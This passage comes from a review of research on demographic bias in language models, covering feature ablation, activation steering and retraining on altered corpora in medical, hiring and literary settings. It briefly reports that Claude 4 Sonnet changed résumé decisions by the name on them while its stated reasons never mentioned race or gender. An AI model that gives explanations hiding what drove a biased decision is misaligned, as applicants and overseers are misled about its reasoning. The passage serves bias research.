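where the three accuracies are those after ablation, before ablation, and for a classifier trained on the right labels. With the Pythia figures from the table, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, drops the judge and picks the features that matter most to a probe for gender. This is cheaper, but it requires gender labels, so it no longer tests whether someone could discover the problem.

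Ablation can also reduce a classifier's use of profession rather than gender. Karvonen and colleagues ablated profession features in their Gemma classifier because it mostly used profession. In the best case, its gender score rose from 64% to 83% and its profession score fell from 86% to 65%. The features therefore separate the two properties fairly well, even if both may be visible in individual words.

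### Recognising a group and relying on it

A model can represent someone's gender without it affecting a decision. The classifiers in the table that were trained on balanced data read activations from the same unmodified models as the biased classifiers, so gender was just as available to them. Their gender scores are still close to 50%, because gender did not help predict the balanced labels.

SHIFT removes gender information from the classifier instead of training the classifier to ignore it. This suits a program built for a single task, but it would work poorly for a general-purpose model, which needs to represent Mary as probably a woman to translate a sentence about her into French.

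Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether ablation can remove stereotypes and leave recognition intact. They gave Gemma-2-9B, in its instruction-following version, lists of eight names or professions and told it to write a label after each, choosing from "Male" and "Female" or from "Black", "White", "Asian" and "Hispanic". The 400 names have accepted labels, so the researchers measured accuracy on them. The 41 professions don't, and an unbiased model would in their view use each label equally often. They measured the distance from that ideal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

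$$KL = \sum_c P(c) \log_2 \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

Here *P*(*c*) is the share of answers that give a profession the label *c*, and *R*(*c*) is the ideal share. The maximum divergence is 1 for gender and 2 for race. If the model labels "nurse" female in all eight lists that contain it, the gender divergence is 1. It is 0.46 if the model does so in seven lists, and 0 if it does so in four.

The researchers chose up to 100 features per layer in two main ways. One ranked features by effect, or how much ablating a feature would change the probability of the model's answer. The other ranked them by correlation, or how closely a feature's strength tracked a particular label. The researchers selected features separately on names and on professions, then ablated each set and ran both tasks again.

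| Features ablated | Race: names correct | Race: profession bias | Gender: names correct | Gender: profession bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.91 | 87.3% | 0.69 |
| By effect, on names | 92.9% | 0.60 | 88.0% | 0.64 |
| By correlation, on names | 95.2% | 1.13 | 87.5% | 0.66 |
| By effect, on professions | 94.3% | 0.70 | 87.3% | 0.66 |
| By correlation, on professions | 81.1% | 1.01 | 87.6% | 0.69 |

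For race, the effect-based features came closest to the goal. Ablating those found with names cut the bias by 34% and lowered accuracy by two points. Ablating the correlation-based features made the bias worse, and ablating those found with professions also damaged the recognition of names. This fits the view that a feature can indicate a group without driving the stereotype.

The intervention reduced gender bias by at most 6%, and for most professions the bias didn't change at all. Shan and Mueller consider gender the easier case because recognition never suffered, but keeping recognition intact is no great achievement when the intervention has so little effect.

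Their check on ordinary sentences is more persuasive for gender. Winogender is a set of 720 sentences in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun doesn't match the occupation's majority gender. Ablating the effect-based features raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%. The reported totals imply that accuracy on the other 480 stayed at about 82% or 83%, so almost all of the improvement came on sentences where a stereotype would mislead the model. Ablating features chosen by correlation instead raised accuracy on the 240 to 78.6%, so the selection method made little difference here. Ablating random features would show whether the choice of features mattered at all.

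### Why education behaved differently

In another task, the model assigned each profession one of five levels of education, from high school to doctoral. Ablating effect-based features had reduced race bias, but in this task it increased the divergence from 1.69 to 2.97. Ablating correlation-based features reduced the divergence from 1.69 to 1.17.

For gender and race, the researchers wanted the same even split for every profession, so an intervention that makes the model ignore the profession lowers the bias score. For education, they compared the model's answers with American labour statistics, in which lawyers and janitors differ for good reason, so a model that ignores the profession gets the task wrong. Without the effect-based features, the model defaulted to "Bachelor", which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. Its answers for teachers went from 75% bachelor's and 25% master's degrees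 to all bachelor's. For counselors, they went from mostly master's degrees to 86% bachelor's and 14% high school.

The score also overstates the improvement from ablating correlation-based features. Before the ablation, the model always gave lawyers a doctoral degree, but afterward it gave them only a bachelor's in 29% of answers. It also gave teachers only a high-school education in 12% of answers. Real workers have a range of education levels, so more varied answers can be closer to the statistics without any improvement in the model's knowledge.

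Scattering could explain part of the result for race too. A model that chose labels at random would have no measurable bias about professions. This model is too accurate on names to be choosing at random, but names give strong evidence for a label and professions give very little. A mild disturbance could therefore change many answers about professions and few about names, even if the model had no separate mechanism for stereotypes.

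The features with the largest effects responded to numbers, dates, computer code and technical writing. Shan and Mueller think the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to demographic groups. A simpler possibility is that these features help the model produce the neatly formatted list that the prompt required. Some of the side effects fit this explanation. Ablating effect-based features made the output 30% less predictable to another language model on average, as measured by perplexity, compared with 4% for correlation-based features. However, the best result for race came with a perplexity increase of only 3.4%.

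Word order also mattered. When the model had to write the label before the name or profession, every ablation for race increased bias and reduced accuracy on names. If the model had separate mechanisms for recognising race and for racial stereotypes, moving the label to the other side of a dash shouldn't reverse the outcome. The separation that Shan and Mueller found for race therefore holds for one format, and their evidence on gender comes mainly from Winogender.

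Their prompts also force a stereotyped answer, because the model has to write either "Male" or "Female" next to "engineer". The answers reveal an association bias, but they don't show whether the model would treat male and female applicants for an engineering job unequally.

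## Race in medical notes and job applications

Two studies from 2025 tested models for unequal treatment by changing only a person's race or gender, one with hospital patients and the other with job applicants. Both also looked for representations of race inside the models. Each tried to reduce the bias by editing the activations and by adding an instruction to the prompt, and they reached opposite conclusions about which works better.

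### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied the 2B and 9B versions of Google's Gemma-2 in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used ready-made sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features for a middle layer of each model.

The texts came from a Boston hospital's records and were discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves. For each summary, the researchers recorded every feature's highest activation on any token, then trained a linear classifier on these numbers to predict whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the classifier mostly had to use other clues.

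In both models, the feature with the largest weight represented mentions of African Americans. On its own, it predicted the patient's race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It was also strongly active on preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients, and on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

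Choosing the feature with a classifier may have favoured one with such associations. If that hospital's notes mention cocaine or prison more often for Black patients, a feature that responds to those words predicts race better than one that responds only to "African-American". But the autoencoder had learned the feature earlier, without race labels, so the link between these words comes from Gemma-2 or the autoencoder rather than the classifier.

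The feature labels also needed checking. An existing catalogue labelled one feature "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the summaries it was active on heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new labels based on the medical text.

### Steering towards "belligerent"

The feature responded to words about violence, so the researchers tested whether increasing its activation would make the models predict violence. They gave each model 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked it to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why. Steering with the feature raised the share of "yes" answers about belligerence by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by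 9 in the larger one.

The two features behind this striking contrast aren't a matched pair. Candidates for a "white" feature in the middle layers also responded to phrases like "white blood cell", so the researchers took one from a later layer. They used separate cases to choose a steering strength that produced many "yes" answers relative to how much it damaged the text, which favours a large effect. The models also had to write down the race first, so the words "African American" in their own answers could have influenced what followed. Adding those words to the accounts, without steering, would show whether the models treat Black patients unequally on this question.

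None of the explanations mentioned race as a reason. In one example, the smaller model first found no sign of risk in the account, but after being steered, it cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication.

### Removing the feature

Ahsan and Wallace first tried ablation on a simple task. They had the models invent 500 patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black. For comparison, they skipped the ablation and instead instructed the models to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes.

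| Condition | Model | Black patients, original | With instruction | With feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation lowered the share more than the instruction did in all three cases. Some of this effect may come from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which the researchers substituted for the whole activation. A lower share isn't always more accurate, since fibroids are more common among Black women. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, compared invented patients with American health statistics. All five models they tested deviated from the real distributions, GPT-4.1 the least.

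The more realistic tasks used real hospital notes. The researchers inserted "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition. Another task used 100 pairs of cases in which every patient should get pain medication. They took the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and compared the result for the Black and white versions:

| Task | Model | Gap (Black minus white) | Reduction from ablation |
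|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | None |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | None |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | None |

If "yes" and "no" were equally likely for a white patient, a gap of 0.51 would make "yes" 62% likely for a Black patient. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

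Ablation barely helped, even though this time the researchers removed seven race-related features from the smaller model and nine from the larger one. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine abuse task, the instruction overcorrected, making "yes" more likely for white patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features in the simple task but mixed with medical concepts in real notes. If so, removing race from the notes could also remove information the model needs for a diagnosis. Hu, Li and Gao (2026) give this some support in *Tracing the Latent Threads*. They looked for race-related neurons in three open models, partly using notes from the same hospital database. Reversing those neurons' effects changed some biased predictions, but much of the bias remained. However, they searched only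 the last four layers, so the remaining bias could be in earlier layers rather than spread over many neurons. When the notes only implied that a patient was white, the words most closely associated with the group in Llama 3.1 8B included "Russia" and "Moscow", presumably because the notes record patients' languages and countries of origin.

### A job at Meta

Internal edits worked much better in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks gave models 111 real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest that the candidate was a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of which explicitly told models neither to discriminate against disadvantaged groups nor to favour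 them.

The models treated the groups almost equally when the prompt said little about the employer. The researchers then added Meta's name, the job locations and text about company culture from its careers page. The table gives the gaps in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean higher rates for Black candidates or women, and "edited" refers to the internal edit described below.

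| Model | Race, simple prompt | Race, Meta | Race, Meta, edited | Gender, Meta | Gender, Meta, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | – | 4.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | – | 2.6 | – |
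| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | – | 6.1 | – |

Karvonen and Marks suspected Meta's language about diversity of causing the gaps, but similar gaps remained in the commercial models after they deleted it. The racial gap disappeared when they had Gemini 2.5 Flash explain its answer first, but a gap of about 7 points returned when they told it to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They conclude that instructions are unreliable for preventing the bias because it depends on unpredictable combinations of details in the prompt.

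The acceptance rates may explain part of this more simply. A slight preference changes the decision only for a borderline candidate, and few candidates can have been borderline with the simple prompt, since the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of them. With the Meta text, Mistral accepted only 40% and Gemma-3 12B 54%, and these two models also had the largest racial gaps. The models may have had the same preference all along, in which case the instructions never removed it. Comparing the logits of "yes" and "no", as Ahsan and Wallace did, would reveal such a preference even where it changes no decision.

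The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but never mentioned race or gender. It accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her 20 years of increasingly responsible work, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, giving the outdated format as one reason.

### Moving race to a midpoint

The internal edit needs access to the activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four open models. They computed the directions from a separate set of artificial prompts about decisions such as hiring and lending.

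1. At each layer, average the activations for the two groups, for example prompts about white people and prompts about Black people. Call the averages *r*<sub>+</sub> and *r*<sub>−</sub>.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that entries with naturally large values don't dominate. Scale the result to length one to get the direction *u*.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

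$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$$

4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation *v* to that midpoint, and do the same for gender:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and the two groups average 3 and 1 along it, so *b* is 2. An activation of (3, 2) has a projection of 3.4. Subtracting 1.4 times *u* gives (2.16, 0.88), whose projection is 2. Setting the projection to zero instead would put the activation below both groups' averages. This simpler edit worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral in early tests but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

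The average gaps shrank to at most 2.4 points, though the gap for a single instruction could still be larger, such as 5.4 points in favour of women in Gemma-3 12B. The models usually lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

The edit closed the gap between white and Black candidates, but it also raised acceptance rates for both groups, a side effect that MMLU doesn't measure. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white and 59% of Black candidates for the Meta job. Afterwards, it accepted 67% of both.

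The edit also worked when only a college suggested the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or Georgetown or Emory. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured the Howard and Morehouse applicants by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured the Georgetown and Emory applicants by 1.0 and 2.1 points respectively. This is good evidence that the directions represent race rather than particular names, since they came from other prompts and not from colleges.

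The two studies used different methods, so this success doesn't show that race is easier to remove from hiring decisions than from medical ones. Ahsan and Wallace ablated a few learned features, mostly in one layer. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, along a direction that captures the average difference between the groups whether or not an autoencoder has a feature for it. Trying their edit on the hospital notes would help show whether the method or the task explains the different results.

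*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested internal edits on a related bias, the tendency of models to continue African American English in standard English. In the six models tested, steering also did better than prompting on every measure of bias, and it reduced one measure based on the models' probabilities by 7% to 21%. The models still often chose the standard English continuation.

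### "Black" as a colour or a race

Deleting information about race could backfire if a model needs it to recognise that a question is sensitive. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment, the later training that makes a model helpful and harmless, can backfire in this way. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share their original training text.

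The researchers asked the model explicit questions, such as whether it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver". They also tested it implicitly by having it match "black" and "white" with words like "wallet" and "revolver". Alignment cut biased answers to the explicit questions from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit task, the share of answers pairing "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with 50% for random matching.

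To find out why, the researchers studied the smaller Llama 3 8B. They patched its activations for "black" and "white" from the matching task into a question asking whether a hidden word refers to race or colour. In the aligned model, the patch pushed the answer towards "color" about as strongly as activations from a prompt explicitly about colours did. In the base model, it barely favoured either answer. Sun and colleagues infer that the aligned model doesn't represent race in the matching task, so its learned caution about race is never triggered.

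The researchers then tried two ways to make the model connect the two words with race. Replacing the words' activations with those from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms reduced them to 42.4%. Fine-tuning also reduced bias on explicit questions, but when the researchers fine-tuned all layers, the model failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, up from 0.7%.

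If the aligned model treats "black" as a colour, though, it may be repeating the colour's associations, as in "black market", rather than a belief about people. Sun and colleagues count such answers as biased because a reader could take them as racial. When names like DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, only 38.5% of the aligned 70B model's answers followed the stereotype, which is below chance. Job applications usually come with names, so the study is only weak evidence that alignment makes hiring decisions less fair to Black candidates.

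This difference may also explain why deleting race helped in one study and adding it helped in the other. Once race is removed, the model represents two résumés that differ only in a name nearly identically, so it makes the same decision for both. The words "black" and "white" still differ as colours, and the model can still match "black" with "guilty". Deletion therefore suits yes-or-no decisions in which race is irrelevant. It is riskier when a model has to recognise a slur, avoid a stereotype or diagnose a condition that is more common in one group.

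### What tests of outputs show

Researchers can find unequal treatment without looking inside a model, and all the hiring gaps above were measured from models' answers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a larger test of this kind on 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

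These gaps are in the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks found, but they are smaller. The prompts gave only basic details of the job, so the results don't show how the newest models would respond to a long company description. The study also doesn't test the internal edit.

An output test covers only the prompts that somebody tries. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.3% of the applications with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names. Yet it was one of the models that favoured Black candidates by 10 points for the job at Meta, so passing one test is weak evidence that a model will pass another.

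Inside the model, the average difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end. The researchers added multiples of this difference to the middle layers for 32 approved applicants with white names. Adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Steering the model in the opposite direction for Black applicants had little effect.

The result shows that the direction can influence a mortgage decision, but not that it normally does. The difference is only about 1% of the size of the activation, so multiplying it by 40 is a drastic change. As a control, the researchers used differences between names from the same racial group. These had much less effect, but they were also much smaller. A random direction of equal length would be a stricter control. Steering mainly changed decisions about Black applicants in Qwen2.5 14B and produced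 no reliable changes in Llama 3.1 8B. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found no feature for race in Gemma-3, although steering along the average difference had worked.

Internal analysis was most useful when it suggested a new test or an explanation. Ahsan and Wallace asked about belligerence because of the words that activated the feature in Gemma-2. In the college experiment, the gap between Howard and Georgetown graduates could have reflected prestige, but editing the race directions indicated that race was the more likely cause. Karvonen and Marks also tried to use a model's features to predict how biased it would become in realistic prompts. They found a suggestive correlation, but they had few models, and attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

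### Presumed origins

Neither the healthcare study nor the hiring study traces its findings to training text. Ahsan and Wallace cite earlier work showing that models inherit and amplify biases in their data, but they don't test whether this explains the feature in Gemma-2. They couldn't test it with the hospital notes, which they used to find the feature and not to train the model.

Human prejudice in the original training text does not easily explain the hiring results, because American employers favour white names in field experiments. Gao and colleagues hypothesise that later alignment training reversed the pattern, but their panel contains only one model from 2023. Comparing base and aligned versions of a model on the same résumés would test this more directly. Sun and colleagues used such a comparison to isolate the effect of alignment on word matching, but the base model already leaned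 towards the stereotype, and they leave the source of that bias to future work.

Researchers do know which medical texts ClinicalBERT, an older and smaller model, was trained on. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines how descriptions of a patient's group change the model's predictions about behaviour and blame. Its training notes come from the same hospital database that Ahsan and Wallace used, so researchers can compare the model's associations with those in the notes. Even if they match, researchers would need to change the notes and retrain the model to show that the notes caused the associations.

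## Models trained on a chosen or altered corpus

Researchers know which notes ClinicalBERT was trained on, so they could search them for the source of its associations. Most models are harder to study this way, because companies keep their training text secret and public collections of web pages are too large for anyone to read. *GPT and Prejudice* (Mahran and Simbeck, 2025) gives these as reasons why studies rarely trace bias to the pretraining text, the raw text a model learns from first.

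Later training makes bias even harder to trace to the original text. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines three common kinds: imitating good answers, learning from preferences between answers, and practising on tasks with checkable results. It estimates that each lowered the sentiment of descriptions of female profiles by 0.9 to 1.2 standard deviations. The sentiment of descriptions of men may have fallen too, so these figures don't measure a gender gap, but they are large enough to hide whatever the original text contributed.

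Researchers who choose the text themselves avoid both problems, but they still can't determine the cause of a bias from word counts. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) studied speech translation models with a known training set, in which the gendered terms were mostly masculine. No model's choice of gender for each term closely matched the term's more frequent gender in that set. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) reports that models trained to fill in missing words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than models trained on the same text to predict the next word.

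### Thirty-seven novels

Mahran and Simbeck trained a small transformer on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, the Brontë sisters and George Eliot. The novels total about 7.6 million tokens. The model has eight layers and 896-dimensional activations. Its prose sounds right for the period but doesn't stay coherent for long.

They then trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on each layer and ran 665 short prompts through the model. They had labelled each prompt with one or more of eleven concepts: female, male, family, marriage, wealth, emotion, love, scandal, duty, class and society. "His wife", for example, is labelled marriage, female and male.

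To match features with concepts, they ranked the prompts by how strongly each feature responded and computed the average precision for every concept. If two prompts out of four have the concept and come first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of prompts that have the concept. Each feature got its best concept as a primary label and, if the score was high enough, the next best as a secondary one. The gap between them is the polarity:

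$$\text{polarity} = \frac{AP_1 - AP_2}{AP_1}$$

A feature in layer 5 scored 0.64 for "male" and about 0.21 for "family", so its polarity is 0.67. Low polarity means a feature mixes two concepts, which Mahran and Simbeck call entanglement.

| Layer | Selective features | Mean polarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 34 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 62 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 105 | 0.24 |
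| 7 | 147 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 142 | 0.23 |

Gender, family and marriage formed a cluster that persisted through all the layers. Its first links to wealth, scandal and society had appeared by layer 4. In layer 8, marriage was strongly tied to wealth and society but only weakly to love. This fits the novels rather well, since a character in *Pride and Prejudice* defends accepting a proposal for financial security.

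Mahran and Simbeck also conclude that the model encodes "male" as a separate concept and "female" as a hub connected to nearly everything else. They speculate that this is because the novels take a woman's point of view. Their strongest detectors respond to "male", including one in layer 6 with an average precision of 0.74. But about 8% of the features in each group have no secondary concept (6 of 74 for "male" and 10 of 121 for "female"), so the contrast seems to hold for a few of the strongest features rather than for the two groups as a whole.

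### What the match can't show

The cluster of gender, family and marriage might have appeared whatever the model had read, because "wife" refers to both women and marriage, so a feature that responds to it counts towards both topics. The cluster may not even require training, since Heap and colleagues found clearly labelled features in networks with random weights. That possibility is hard to rule out here because the prompts were two or three words long.

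The link between marriage and wealth is more interesting because it doesn't follow from English vocabulary. Still, it depends on which prompts Mahran and Simbeck wrote and how they labelled them. They accept that other concepts might have given different results.

The finding that entanglement grows with depth is more doubtful. The claim that early layers are purer depends on the nine features in layer 2, because the four in layer 1 have the lowest polarity of all. Mahran and Simbeck also used the same threshold in every layer, keeping only features whose strength passed 5.0. The autoencoders' reconstruction error grew thirteenfold from the first layer to the last, even though the direction of the reconstructions became more accurate. This suggests the activations grew, which would let more features pass a fixed threshold in later layers.

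The study is therefore evidence that the features correspond to the novels. To show that the novels caused the features, Mahran and Simbeck would need at least a second model, identical except for its training text. They also didn't ablate any features, so it's unknown whether the model uses them when it generates text.

### Changing the pronouns in Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) had already made such a comparison, though only of outputs. Pythia is a set of 16 open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained all sizes on text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each model. Anyone can return to a checkpoint, change the text that comes next, and resume training.

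"Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" describes an experiment on models of four sizes. The researchers returned each model to the point where 7% of its training remained, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the rest of the text, and trained it to the end again. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21% of training with the same change.

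They measured bias with two tests. In their version of WinoBias, the model reads a sentence about two people, such as a mover asking a librarian for directions to the books, and chooses "him" or "her" for the librarian. A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. In CrowS-Pairs, each pair has one sentence that is more stereotyped than the other, and the score is how often the model assigns the higher probability to that sentence.

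The WinoBias score fell at every model size, and it fell more in larger models. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models. The two tests gave conflicting results on the models' initial bias. Biderman and colleagues read the WinoBias results as a sign that larger models are less stereotyped, but on CrowS-Pairs the larger models began with more bias. The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and the researchers leave open whether the bias or the test was unstable.

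This is much stronger evidence of causation than the novels provide. The original and retrained models share their weights up to the checkpoint and are then trained on the same documents in the same order, so the pronouns are the only planned difference. Two separate collections of text would differ in many other ways.

The experiment leaves some doubt about how changing the pronouns affected the models. After training on billions of tokens that almost never include "he", a model may have become more likely to predict "her" in every context. If half the occupations in the test are stereotypically female, a model that always answers "her" scores exactly 0.5 and looks unbiased. A general shift toward "her" can't explain why the largest model fell below 0.5, but it could explain much of the change in the others. Such a shift would require only a higher logit for "her", and tests of outputs can't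 distinguish that from a change in how the model represents librarians or movers.

A late edit shows that pronouns can shift the score, but not where the original bias came from. The first 93% of training may have created the bias through something other than pronouns.

### Better controls

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated the experiment on two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and addressed the first doubt. They changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned an occupation on which the model showed bias, making them feminine for stereotypically male jobs and masculine for stereotypically female ones. They then tested the models by giving them a pronoun and asking which of two people it referred to, so a general tendency to produce "her" would not determine the answer.

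Bias fell in both models and for both kinds of job. Unlike in Pythia, it fell further in the smaller model, but the smaller model also trained on altered text for 500 steps, compared with 150 for the larger one.

Nadkarni and colleagues trained three times on each version of the text, including the unaltered one. The repeats mattered because identical runs gave different results, which they attribute to how training is split across processors. The repeats also guard against a problem with how they picked sentences. They chose ones on which the model was biased at one moment, and some of that bias would probably disappear in any new run.

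They call a property of the text a cause of a behaviour if changing that property measurably changes the behaviour, even if other causes remain.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) address the second doubt in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* by retraining from scratch. They used a small model similar to BERT and a collection of about 100 million words, in which male terms are twice as common as female ones. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender reversed. This enlarged the collection by 59%, lowered the model's average score on CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, and at first reduced how quickly the model learned grammar.

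That slowdown could have explained the result, since better models tend to show more bias on these tests (a correlation of 0.83 across nine small models). So Trhlik and colleagues trained another model with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. Its performance dropped as much, but its bias fell only a little. Duplicating the gendered sentences without reversing them would be a stricter control, because it would repeat the same subject matter.

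They did the same for toxic text. Deleting all toxic sentences reduced bias substantially, while deleting the same number of harmless ones reduced it less. But when they had Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences politely, bias barely fell, possibly because the rewriting introduced new biases.

### Looking inside a retrained model

None of these retraining studies examined activations, but Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) did in *Is She Even Relevant?*, using a Dutch version of BERT that they trained from scratch. After about 20 passes through the training text, a linear classifier could clearly separate female from male words. Yet in short sentences such as the Dutch for "She is a plumber", the activation for "plumber" often stayed on the male side. They could tell from saved checkpoints when the gender direction formed, but they couldn't tell which part of the text was responsible because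 they trained on only one version of it.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of toxicity, comes closest to combining the two approaches. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B on ordinary web text mixed with 0% to 25% text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then trained a probe on every attention head to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with the most 4chan text, and more heads reached high accuracy. About 11 of the 50 tokens closest to the best probe's direction were toxic, compared with 6 in the model without 4chan.

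A toy experiment suggests a reason. Li and colleagues measured a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length one. In a tiny transformer with more features than dimensions, rare features overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples. If the same holds for demographic concepts, deleting most mentions of a group could leave a model with a blurrier representation of it, which would be harder to edit without side effects.

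The difference in OLMo is small and may not be due to toxicity. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the model trained with 4chan data had about 28% more training text overall. Training another model with the same amount of polite forum posts in place of the 4chan data would show whether toxicity made the difference.

Chandna and colleagues also combined altered text with internal analysis, but only in fine-tuning. The set of important edges changed even when the new text was Shakespeare's. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have changed how a pretraining corpus portrays a social group, retrained the model, and compared the features learned before and after.

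### The experiment that would join them

Such an experiment could start from the novels and a single link, such as one between men and money.

1. Make an altered copy of the novels by reversing the gender of people in passages about money. Make a control copy by reversing the same number of gendered words in other passages.
2. Train several models on each of the three versions, using the same sets of starting weights and the same order of text.
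3. Measure the link in the same way in every model, and in untrained copies.
4. Ablate the features that carry the link, at their normal strength, and check whether the model still favours "he" in sentences about money.

Suppose that 30% of the features for money also respond to male words in the original models, 29% in the control models and 12% in the altered models. If repeated runs differ by only 3 points, the passages about money account for about 17 points of this overlap, which is the difference between the control and altered models. The remaining 12 points would need another explanation.

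Comparing features across models is difficult because, as Paulo and Belrose found, autoencoders trained with different random seeds can learn different features. A feature missing from the altered model's autoencoder might still exist in the model. Researchers would have to train several autoencoders per model, or compute a gender direction from matched sentences instead.

A simpler variant would test the idea of "female" as a hub by reversing every gendered word in all 37 novels, including names and titles, while keeping the prompts the same. If the hub comes from the novels, it should move to "male". If it stays with "female", the prompts or their labels probably created it.

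Training models at this scale takes modest computing time. Trhlik and colleagues needed about 30 hours of processor time for each model, so training five models on each of three versions would take about 450 hours, less than training BERT once. Repeating just the last 7% of training for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters takes roughly 2,300 hours for a single run with one change to the text. Researchers can't retrain a large model for every passage that might have shaped it, so they also try to estimate a text's effect without retraining.

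## Estimating which training texts produced a feature

An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate what would change if researchers deleted one training text and retrained the model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to statistics in the 1970s and credits Koh and Liang with adapting it to neural networks in 2017. Brunet and colleagues soon used it to link the bias in word vectors to newspaper articles. In 2026, several studies applied it to attention heads, directions and learned features inside language models.

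### The formula

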